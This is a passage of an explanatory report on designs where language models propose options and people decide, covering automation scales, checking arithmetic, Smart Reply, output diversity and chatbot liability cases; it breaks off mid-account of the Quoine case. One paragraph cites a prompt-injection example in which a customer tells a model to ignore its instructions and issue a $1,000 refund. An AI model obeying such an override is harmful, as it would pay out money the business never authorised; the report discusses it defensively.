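# Language models that propose options and leave the decision to a person

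## What it means for a model to propose and a person to decide

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies use such models to answer customers, draft contracts and write routine letters. In some companies, the model's output takes effect directly, so a customer receives an answer or money before any employee has looked at the case. In others, the model prepares a reply, a remedy or a contract clause, and an employee decides whether to use, change or discard it. Vendors and researchers call this arrangement "human in the loop", "copilot" or "AI-assisted workflow". Its appeal is that a person can stop a model's mistake if they see it early enough.

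How often people stop a model's output from taking effect depends partly on how the product divides the work between them. This report distinguishes four designs. In a *several options* design, the model offers a short list, and a person picks one, edits one or writes something else. In a *single draft* design, the model offers one answer, which a person sends, edits or discards. A *supervised agent* acts on its own while a person watches and can take over. Under *full automation*, the model's output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case.

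### One complaint, step by step

In an invented but ordinary case, a customer buys an $80 ceramic lamp that arrives with a cracked base. She writes to the shop with a photograph and asks what the shop will do.

Before the model produces anything, the software collects the customer's message, the order record and the parts of the refund policy that cover damaged goods. A general-purpose model has no reliable information about this shop's policy, so builders often add retrieval-augmented generation, which *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) explains. The software splits the company's documents into pieces and stores them in a database. When a question comes in, the software compares it with the pieces and passes the closest matches to the model. If the search misses the clause on fragile goods, the model writes its proposal without it, and the proposal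 may read just as smoothly.

The model then returns three options:

| Option | Policy clause | Cost to the shop | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund in full | 4.1: refund for transit damage reported within 14 days | $80 | Customer wrote on day 3; photograph shows the crack |
| Replacement lamp | 4.2: replacement if the item is in stock | $47 | Twelve in stock; delivery takes four days |
| Part credit, customer keeps the lamp | 4.5: credit if the item still works | $25 | The crack is in the base and the lamp may still light |

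The employee can pick a row as it stands, edit one (say, by raising the credit to $35 because the customer has been patient), or reject all three. If two colleagues mentioned cracked bases that morning, a replacement from the same batch would probably arrive broken too, and the order record contains nothing about those reports.

The software sends the payment instruction only when the employee presses a button. The model has no connection to the payment system, which limits the harm from deliberate manipulation as well as from honest mistakes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a diagram in which a customer tells the model to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. If a model can trigger refunds itself, the shop has to rely on filters and permission checks to stop such a message. In the lamp case, the message can at worst put a bad row in the table the employee sees.

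Last, the software records which options it displayed, which one the employee chose, what the employee changed, and when. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a similar log, with the time of each approval and the reviewer's identity, so that auditors can follow it later. The shop can also use the log to count how often employees change a proposal, although a count near zero could mean either that the proposals are excellent or that nobody is reading them.

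Commercial products work similarly, usually with one suggestion at a time. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, sells a feature that places a suggested reply or action where the employee would otherwise type. In an example Zendesk gives for online shops, a customer wants to cancel one item from an order. The employee approves a message asking for the order number, then a message asking which item, and then the cancellation and refund, which the software carries out. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, an administrator can approve an action such as an order lookup in advance, and the software then performs it automatically and logs it. The same product can therefore read data automatically but present a single draft for an employee to approve before it moves money.

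Approval is also a weaker check when the employee cannot see everything they are approving. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* warns that if a suggested macro (a stored reply with associated actions) includes an attachment, approving the macro sends the attachment to the customer, even though the employee cannot preview it.

### Six ways to divide the work

Meincke and Terwiesch, of the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, sort the possibilities into six workflows. Their running example is a patient preparing for surgery. The table below applies the same workflows to the broken lamp.

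| Workflow | What happens to the complaint | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Person responds, chatbot audits later | An employee answers alone; a model searches past chats for mistakes | Person decides, model audits |
| 2. Person responds, chatbot audits live | An employee answers; a model flags a wrong statement while the chat is open | Person decides, model audits |
| 3. Chatbot recommends, person decides and responds | The model lists a few remedies; an employee chooses | Several options |
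| 4. Chatbot prepares, person responds | The model writes one finished reply; an employee reads, edits and sends it | Single draft |
| 5. Chatbot responds, person audits live | A chatbot handles the chat; an employee oversees several chats at once | Supervised agent |
| 6. Chatbot responds, person audits later | The chatbot settles the complaint; managers review chats from time to time | Full automation |

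Meincke and Terwiesch give the third and fourth workflows different purposes, though the two look similar. In the third, the model narrows a hypothetical hospital network's thousands of doctors to a handful who suit the patient, and the operator picks one and explains the choice. The fourth is meant to save time. The model writes the patient's instructions for the day of surgery, and the operator's job is to "simply read and approve the message", with minor edits if necessary. An operator given a list has to choose an option to continue, but one given a finished message is supposed to check it for problems and can send it without reading it.

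The fourth and fifth workflows are not sharply separated. In Meincke and Terwiesch's example of the fifth, the operator must approve each of the chatbot's replies before it is sent. This amounts to reviewing a single draft, with less time per case. They also describe a version in which a second chatbot monitors the conversation and alerts the operator, who handles only the exceptions. In that version, most replies reach the customer without a human decision. A company that says it "supervises" its chatbot could mean either, so it helps to ask how many chats each employee oversees. Meincke and Terwiesch identify that number as the difficulty of the fifth workflow.

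They also count all six workflows as having a human in the loop, though the term fits the sixth only loosely. The manager reads the lamp chat two weeks after the customer has received the refund, so the review may improve only later refunds.

Wharton's (2025) guide for managers later reduces the framework to four situations: a chatbot, a chatbot with light human supervision, humans with AI to assist, and humans. It no longer distinguishes a list of options from a finished draft, although the employee has to do different things with each.

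Meincke and Terwiesch suggest the first two workflows for high-risk tasks, the middle two for complex decisions, and the last two for simple requests in large numbers. They report no trial that compares the six. OpenAI's guide also leads to a different answer for our complaint. It lists refund approval as a good task for an agent because refunds involve judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. OpenAI then advises builders to rate each of the agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, according to whether the action is reversible and how much money it moves, and to use the ratings to trigger a pause for checks. Both sides agree that a refund takes judgement, but they disagree about whether a person should therefore make the decision by default or only when the stakes are high.

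### A scale from 1978

The idea of grading these arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and included a scale with ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they made the scale because people at the time tended to think a system was either automated or not.

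Later authors mostly quote the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens worded it in a 2000 paper. The levels in that version match today's designs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Person alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | A full menu |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Several options |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Single draft |
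| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Single draft with an approve button |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Supervised agent |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervised agent, if the person is watching |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Full automation with later audits |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Full automation |
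| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Full automation |

The original 1978 scale was worded somewhat differently. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) paraphrases its lowest levels as ones where a person did the whole job until the computer carried out the decision. So even at the bottom of the scale, a machine could do what the refund software does after the employee presses the button.

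Researchers still use this scale to classify systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to 36 systems in which a person and a program analyse data together through charts. Twenty of them offered the person a few options.

The scale has a well-known weakness: its single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises this objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and proposes treating human control and automation as separate dimensions, so that a design can score high on both. In the lamp complaint, for example, the model does the searching, costing and writing, while the employee keeps the whole decision. Meincke and Terwiesch's second workflow fits the single line even less well, because in it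 the computer checks the person.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided the work differently, by asking who monitors the situation, who generates the options, who selects one and who implements it. At the level they call Decision Support, which includes the lamp complaint, the person and the computer both generate options, the person selects one, and the computer implements it. At the level they call Rigid System, the computer alone generates the options and the person can only choose among them. In practice, the difference is whether the screen has a box where the employee can write a different option.

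They tested their ten levels on thirty students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen towards a deadline. The students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out actions. They dealt with fewer when they generated strategies with the computer than when they did so alone, and it made no significant difference whether the person or the computer chose the strategy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a related experiment from 1999, found that people and computers generating options together did significantly worse than either doing it alone. A fast game with boxes is very different from a refund policy, and these results are weak evidence about language models. They do show that combining a person's ideas with a machine's can take more attention than it is worth.

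### Why people expect fewer errors

Designers of these products worry most about *hallucination*, which is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. In the lamp case, the model might cite a clause 4.6 that does not exist, in the same confident tone as the real ones. Meincke and Terwiesch defend the third workflow by arguing that models are good at generating options, but that a person should come last because models hallucinate. Their argument depends on several separate claims, each of which could be wrong.

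The most obvious difference is timing. An employee who notices the false clause before pressing the button prevents the error, whereas an auditor who notices it afterwards has to ask for the money back. This only helps if the employee can spot the error. A wrong order number is visible on the screen, but an employee will notice a missing clause only by remembering the policy or looking it up.

The employee also knows things the model was never given, such as this morning's talk of cracked bases. Zendesk's procedures allow for a version of this by letting a company include manual steps for the employee, such as checking a stock system that the software cannot reach. If the person and the model really know different things, they might achieve *complementarity*, which means that together they do better than either does alone. This standard is demanding, because improving on the model's drafts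 is not enough if the employee would have made fewer mistakes without them.

A third claim, mainly a legal one, is that a proposal on an employee's screen binds nobody, while the same sentence sent straight to a customer may commit the company. In 2024, for example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong advice from its chatbot.

The claim that belongs to lists alone is that alternatives reveal doubt. If the policy is unclear about a lamp that still lights, a single draft settles the question silently, while a refund next to a part credit shows the employee that there is a question. But the options come from one model reading one set of documents. If it has the wrong delivery date, all three rows may be wrong together, and the employee will be choosing carefully among mistakes. (How much a list helps depends on how often it contains the right answer, which experiments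 with narrowed lists have measured.)

Finally, when a person decides, someone is answerable for the decision. The log records who made it, and a person who expects to explain a decision may take more care over it. But if that person had just forty seconds to find an error, the log may only show whom to blame for missing it.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking or to miss what it leaves out, works against all of these. Bainbridge (1983) raised a related concern in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating an industrial process can enlarge the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Kaber and Endsley go further, and their argument applies directly to reviewing drafts. They count a person who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions as already out of the loop, along with people who only watch dials. Such a person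 tends to trust the computer too much, lose track of the situation and, over time, forget how to do the job by hand, so on this view requiring approval contributes to the problem it was meant to solve. Doctors who check drafted replies to patients are a more recent test case.

### The arithmetic of checking a single draft

Some simple algebra shows how good a checker has to be. Suppose a share *e* of the model's drafts is wrong. The person catches and corrects a share *d* of the wrong drafts, and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, for example by "correcting" a refund that was already the right amount. The share of cases that end up wrong is then

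remaining error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term represents the errors that slip through, and the right-hand term represents those the checker adds. In an invented example with 1,000 complaints, *e* = 5% and *f* = 1%, 50 drafts go out wrong if nobody checks them. If the person catches 60% of the wrong drafts, 20 slip through and the person spoils 9.5 of the 950 good ones, for a total of 29.5 errors. If the person catches only 10%, 45 slip through and the total rises to 54.5, which is more than the 50 errors the shop would make by sending every draft unread.

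The checker breaks even when the remaining error equals *e*, which happens at *d* = *f*(1 − *e*)/*e*, or 19% here. A checker who spoils one good draft in a hundred therefore does net harm if they catch fewer than about one wrong draft in five.

As the model improves, the person has to catch a larger share of its errors to break even. If only 2% of drafts are wrong and *f* stays at 1%, the person has to catch 49% of the wrong ones. If 1% are wrong, the person has to catch 99% of them, which hardly anyone could manage. A better model probably also makes the person worse at checking, since, as Kaber and Endsley note, people are especially prone to overtrust automation that rarely fails. The total number of errors may still fall, but less and less of the improvement will be due to the person.

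Complementarity requires the combination to beat both the model alone and the people alone. Suppose the employees, working without drafts, would get 40 of the 1,000 complaints wrong. A checker who catches 30% of the wrong drafts brings the total to 44.5 errors, which is fewer than the model makes alone but more than the employees make alone. With these numbers, the checker must catch more than 39% of the wrong drafts for the combination to beat both.

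The formula treats all errors as equal, and they often aren't. Suppose a wrong draft that slips through costs the shop $80 and a correct draft that the checker spoils costs $5. Even the checker who catches 10% of wrong drafts then reduces losses from $4,000 to about $3,650, despite increasing the number of errors. A shop that cares about rare, expensive mistakes may sensibly keep such a checker.

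Checking also takes time. At one minute per draft, 1,000 drafts take nearly 17 hours, and the good checker prevents 20.5 errors in that time, or one every 49 minutes. When companies say they will need a human in the loop, "that is when it gets expensive," Terwiesch says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Fix What's Wrong with Customer Service*.

The obvious remedy is to check fewer drafts. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals, and recommends pausing for review only where human judgement changes the outcome. Suppose the software can pick out 200 of the 1,000 complaints, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the good checker reads only those complaints, 27.6 errors remain in total, slightly fewer than after reading all 1,000, and the work takes a fifth of the time. The break-even point for those 200 complaints is 4%.

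All of this depends on the software sending doubtful cases to the person, but products can do the reverse. In one of the two modes Zendesk describes, the software scores its confidence in each suggestion and shows only those above a threshold. Employees write the doubtful replies themselves unless they ask for a suggestion. That may well be sensible, but the drafts the software shows them automatically are the ones most likely to be right, so a human check adds the least to them.

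## Gmail's suggested replies and the making of distinct options

A list gives a person a choice only if the items on it really differ. Google faced this problem about ten years ago with Smart Reply, a feature that showed three short answers under an incoming email so that people could reply with one tap on a phone. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system as it ran in Inbox by Gmail, an app Google has since closed. The technology is out of date, but the engineers wrote explicit rules for keeping the three answers distinct, and anyone who builds a list with a modern language model needs some substitute for those rules.

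### How Smart Reply picked three answers

Before suggesting replies to an email, Smart Reply used a small neural network to estimate how likely the recipient was to answer it from a phone. The network used the words of the email and facts about the sender, such as whether the recipient had replied to them before. If the estimate fell below a threshold, Smart Reply suggested nothing. About 11% of messages passed this filter. The engineers wanted it to remove newsletters and automatic notices, as well as open-ended questions and sensitive topics that a short reply would handle badly.

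A second network then scored possible replies. It estimated how probable a reply was by going through it word by word and multiplying the probabilities:

P(reply | email) = P(word 1 | email) × P(word 2 | email, word 1) × P(word 3 | email, words 1–2) × …

Today's language models produce text from the same kind of word-by-word probabilities, but Google let this network choose only from a fixed set of replies. The engineers built the set from the most frequent sentences in users' anonymised emails. They restricted the network because the most likely reply in real correspondence may be misspelt ("your the best!") or too familiar ("thanks hon!"). Such a system can pick the wrong stock answer, but it can't make up a policy clause or write anything as specific as a reply about a cracked lamp.

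The engineers had also sorted the stock answers by meaning, so that "Ha ha", "lol" and "Oh that's funny!" were in one group. They started with 100 groups, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and gave each a few example sentences. An algorithm then added similar sentences to these groups and formed new groups from sentences that fitted none of them. Human raters checked the results.

The groups came into use at the last step. In an example from Kannan and colleagues, an email asks, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" The software lowered the scores of replies that would suit almost any email, such as a bare "Yes!", and the ten best that remained were all ways of accepting. It then reduced them to three:

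1. Go down the list from the highest score, and keep a reply only if no reply from its group is already on the list.
2. If the first two replies include a clear yes and none of the first three is a no, replace the third with a refusal. To find one, run the network again on refusals only.
3. If the replies are all negative, do the reverse and put in a yes.

The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two come from different groups, yet they commit the user to the same meeting. Without the forced refusal, the user could have chosen only how to phrase an acceptance. Kannan and colleagues suspect that refusals score badly because people say yes more often in email and tend to decline less directly. A system that ranks replies by how common they are will therefore serve people who want to accept, unless someone adds a rule for people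 who want to decline.

### Usage, and what Gmail offers now

By 2016, people used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from Inbox on phones. Bullock (2017), in *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail*, put the figure at 12% as Google brought the feature to the main Gmail app. In 2018 a Google vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, said over 10% of Gmail replies were "machine written and human accepted", according to iTnews' *Google packs more AI into its G Suite*. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) focuses on a different way of choosing candidate replies, but the filter, the grouping and the forced refusal remain.

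Of the suggestions people used in 2016, 45% were first on the list, 35% second and 20% third. Kannan and colleagues conclude from the 20% that variety is crucial, since the third place usually held the contrasting answer. Their experiment is better evidence. When they turned off the rules for variety and showed the three highest-scoring replies, people tapped suggestions about 7.5% less often, so 100 taps would have become 92 or 93. The effect is modest, although the average may hide a larger one among people who wanted to decline. A tap also doesn't show whether the person would have written the same thing without the suggestion.

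In January 2026 Google replaced these stock answers with Suggested Replies, which its language model Gemini writes for the conversation at hand. In an example from Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, an aunt asks whether she should bring cake instead of pie, and Gemini drafts an answer in the user's style, which the user can refine before approving it. On some paid plans the draft can include details from the user's other emails, such as flight times or hotel booking codes. Users need to check these details, which stock answers such as "Yes, I can" did not contain. According to Google's help page, they can open a list of the emails that Gemini drew on. Neither source describes a rule that one of the suggestions must be a refusal.

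A second feature, Help me write, produces a single draft of a whole email from a short instruction. Since July 2026, users have been able to revise the draft by typing further requests in their own words (Google, *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail*, 2026). On 10 November 2026, Google began extending a version without personalisation to all adult users of its Workspace office software, switched on by default (Google, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported, from Google's internal data, that 70% of business users of Help me write took Gemini's suggestion. This figure is a share of users, not of drafts, and does not measure how much users edited the text.

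### Why three samples are often one answer

The simplest way to get three options from a language model is to send the same request three times. The model picks each word partly at random, so the wording will vary, but the options often mean the same thing. Researchers call this tendency to fall back on the same few answers *mode collapse*.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and had each of more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity between embeddings, where 1 is the closest possible match. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above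 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Adding a second model may not add much variety, because the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers overstate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look more alike than answers to different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded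 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after the correction. Neither team has a matched set of human answers, which may also be repetitive, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. In the current text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues concede part of the point and describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

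For someone designing a list of options, whether three samples will differ from one another matters more than the comparison with people. Schaeffer and colleagues found little variety when they collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Three responses drawn at random from those 617 would all use the river about 62% of the time.

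Companies sometimes want a model's samples to agree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after training on human preferences, models gave answers with only one meaning to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. That may be fine when a question has one right answer, but it is a problem when a policy allows three remedies and the model proposes the same one every time.

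Adding randomness doesn't make the options varied enough. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the sameness persists even at high *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance. They trace part of it to the fixed markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation and a remedy. Companies train their models on human ratings of answers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raters favour text that sounds familiar, even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection, in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The more typical answer, meaning the one to which a model not yet trained on such ratings assigned a higher probability, tended to score higher for helpfulness.

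A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. If several answers are equally good, the mathematics of the training turns an answer's original probability *p* into a new one proportional to

*p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly raters prefer familiar answers, and β is how firmly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Whenever α is above zero, γ is above 1 and common answers become more common. Suppose a model originally proposed a refund for the broken lamp 60% of the time, a replacement 30% and a partial credit 10%, and that raters consider all three equally good. With γ = 3, the shares become 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The chance that three separate samples are all refunds rises from 22% to 69%.

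The remedy is to change the request. The standard prompt tells the model to generate five possible responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full range of possibilities. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, which pushes the model towards unusual ones. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when asked for jokes with their probabilities, it gives something closer to the whole range it learned before the later training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) fits this account, since the models it tested could also describe a spread of answers that they failed to produce when sampled.

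Zhang and colleagues tested the prompt on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 starting points for each and 30 answers per starting point, in batches of five. Measured by embeddings, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from repeated single requests. They also recruited 30 people per task to judge pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| What the prompt asked for | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
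|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Plain list of five | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Five with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts further doubt on the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 67% of the answers in up to 20 tries when the prompt asked for all of them, and 56% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. It therefore seems safer to credit the request for a whole set at once than the probabilities. A model that has its first option in context when it writes the second can at least avoid repeating itself.

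In the creative tasks, both kinds of list lowered the quality of the writing somewhat, though less so in larger models. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that quality drops if a single request asks for too many answers. On factual questions with at least 20 valid answers each, nearly everything the models listed was still correct. None of these tests involved a customer or a refund policy. The probabilities describe how typical an answer is, but a help desk employee who sees "0.08" beside a partial credit could easily read it as an 8% chance of being right, so a product that uses this prompt should probably hide the numbers.

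Other remedies also have limits. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead changes the training so that special markers in the request produce different kinds of answer, but only people who can train the model can use this method.

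### Three refund letters or three remedies

For the broken lamp, a model given the same request three times might return the replies in the left-hand column below. The employee needs the list in the right-hand column.

| | Three rewordings | Three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | "We're so sorry about your lamp! We have refunded the full $80." | Refund $80 |
| B | "Thank you for the photograph. A full refund of $80 is on its way." | Send a replacement, at a cost of $47 |
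| C | "Please accept our apologies. You will have your $80 back within five days." | Credit $25, and the customer keeps the lamp |

The letters in the left-hand column differ mainly in tone. The shop pays $80 whichever one the employee sends, and nothing on the screen suggests that the policy allows anything else. The list may even do harm, because choosing from it resembles making a decision, and the log will record that an employee considered three options and picked one. Letter C also contains a promise about timing that the other two lack, which an employee who likes its politeness may not notice.

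Embedding similarity is a poor guard against this. A letter offering a refund and a letter offering a replacement share most of their words, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas answering the same request often have similarity scores above 0.7. Smart Reply's method suits the problem better. The software can label each proposal by what it does (refund, replace, credit, refuse, or ask for more information) and keep the best one under each label. These labels are easier to define than the purposes of all email, because a shop has only a few remedies.

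The forced refusal transfers less well to the shop. Someone invited to a meeting can always decline, but the shop would be wrong to refuse this customer, who reported the damage within the 14 days the policy allows. A rule that always inserts a "no" would show a wrong option in every such case. The shop could instead reserve the last option for asking the customer a question or for escalating the case to a person with more authority.

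### How many suggestions to show

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) measured how much longer it takes people to read more options. They had 156 people write four emails each, averaging 46 words, with zero, one, three or six suggestions at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, an early language model, and appeared in a pop-up list as people typed.

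| Suggestions at a time | Time per email | Time to choose a phrase | Lists from which people took a phrase | Accepted phrases that people edited | Suggested words in the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 s | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 188 s | 2.4 s | 10% | 26% | 14.7 |
| 3 | 209 s | 4.0 s | 15% | 20% | 21.5 |
| 6 | 247 s | 5.5 s | 19% | 18% | 19.7 |

Six suggestions made people significantly slower than one or none, and the other differences in total time could be due to chance. Each extra phrase added about 0.6 seconds to the time people took to choose. Native English speakers were no faster with one suggestion (148 seconds) than with none (140 seconds), while others were a little faster with one. Still, 62% of people considered three suggestions "just right", compared with 44% for six and 34% for one.

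Buschek and colleagues take the fall in editing as a sign that people found phrases that suited them. This is plausible, but people may also examine a phrase less critically once they have picked it over others. Buschek and colleagues raise a similar doubt about why non-native speakers accepted more suggestions. The phrases may have helped them more, or they may have found problems harder to spot. The experiment did not test for errors, so it can't settle either question.

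The suggestions also changed what people wrote. In one task, a recruiter had to confirm an interview with a candidate after a phone call. Phrases that mentioned the earlier contact, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. With suggestions, they wrote more stock phrases such as "let me know if you have any questions". These are selected examples from a small study, but a help desk should take the pattern seriously, because much of what its employees contribute is details that the software doesn't have.

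The length of each suggestion matters as well as the number. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who compared suggestions for single sentences with suggestions for whole emails. People finished faster with whole-email suggestions because they were editing text they hadn't written. With sentence suggestions, they wrote more original content and felt more in control. *Content-Driven Local Response* tries an approach between the two for phones, with sentence suggestions first and then an optional pass over the whole email.

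Complete replies to a complaint are much longer than the phrases in Buschek and colleagues' lists. At 240 words a minute, three 60-word replies take 45 seconds to read, and a busy employee will probably skim them or take the first. In both Smart Reply and the 2021 experiment, people chose the top item most often, but the software had also ranked that item best, so it is hard to tell whether position or quality explains the choice. Three remedies described in five or six words each take a few seconds to read. A help desk can show the remedies as short labels with their costs, let the employee choose one, and only then have the model write the letter. The employee still has to read the letter, but reads one instead of three and already knows which remedy it should contain.

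## Commitments that software made with no person checking

When software sends a letter itself, the company may already owe the customer something by the time an employee sees it. In two rulings on this problem, the company whose system had gone wrong lost. One concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars, and the other concerned more than 3,000 bitcoins.

### A chatbot's answer about bereavement fares

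Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the answer. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

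The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, which contradicted the answer. On that page, Air Canada stated that it did not accept bereavement requests after the customer had completed the trip.

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day and learned the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee on the phone mentioned applying later. Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and, a few days later, a flight home for $845.38, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

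Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, and that its tariff, the document with its contract terms, protected it. Rivers rejected the tariff defence because the airline never supplied the relevant part of the document.

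Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. Canadian law required him to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it made an untrue or misleading statement, that it did so negligently, that he reasonably relied on the statement, and that relying on it caused him a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline did not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

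The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages seem to be $20 too low. The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36 and so replaced a correct figure of Moffatt's with a wrong one. He made a second $10 error when adding up what the outbound flight should have cost. In the formula for checking drafts, *f* stands for the first kind of error, in which a careful reviewer makes a correct figure wrong.

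The decision has limited authority. The law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, and Hedley (2024), in a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or a set of prewritten answers. Because the ruling was based on a lack of reasonable care, a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might be able to defend itself.

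Rivers remarked that it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. This is the most useful point for designs that put an employee between the model and the customer. The airline would have been no less responsible for the same wrong answer if an employee had approved it, so the approval step only helps if the employee stops the message.

An employee probably could have caught this mistake. The correct policy was one click away, and other Air Canada employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow applications after travel. Still, the mistake was only a few words in a mostly correct and helpful answer. The phone call also shows that talking to a person is not enough, since nothing in the decision suggests that the employee who quoted the fare knew what the chatbot had written.

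### Ether at 250 times the market price

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), software had made contracts that nobody on either side knew about until afterwards. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main *market-maker*, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program set these offers using prices from other exchanges, and Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the program accounted for about 98% of market-making trades on the exchange. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program there.

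The failure took six days to develop:

1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to Quoter. Quoter lost its outside prices and stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went out, because the setting for such alerts was off.
2. Customers gradually used up the offers that were left.
3. The exchange used the offers on display to judge whether customers who had borrowed ether could pay it back. By 19 April there were so few that two borrowers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, appeared unable to. The exchange automatically began buying ether on their behalf, at the best price available.
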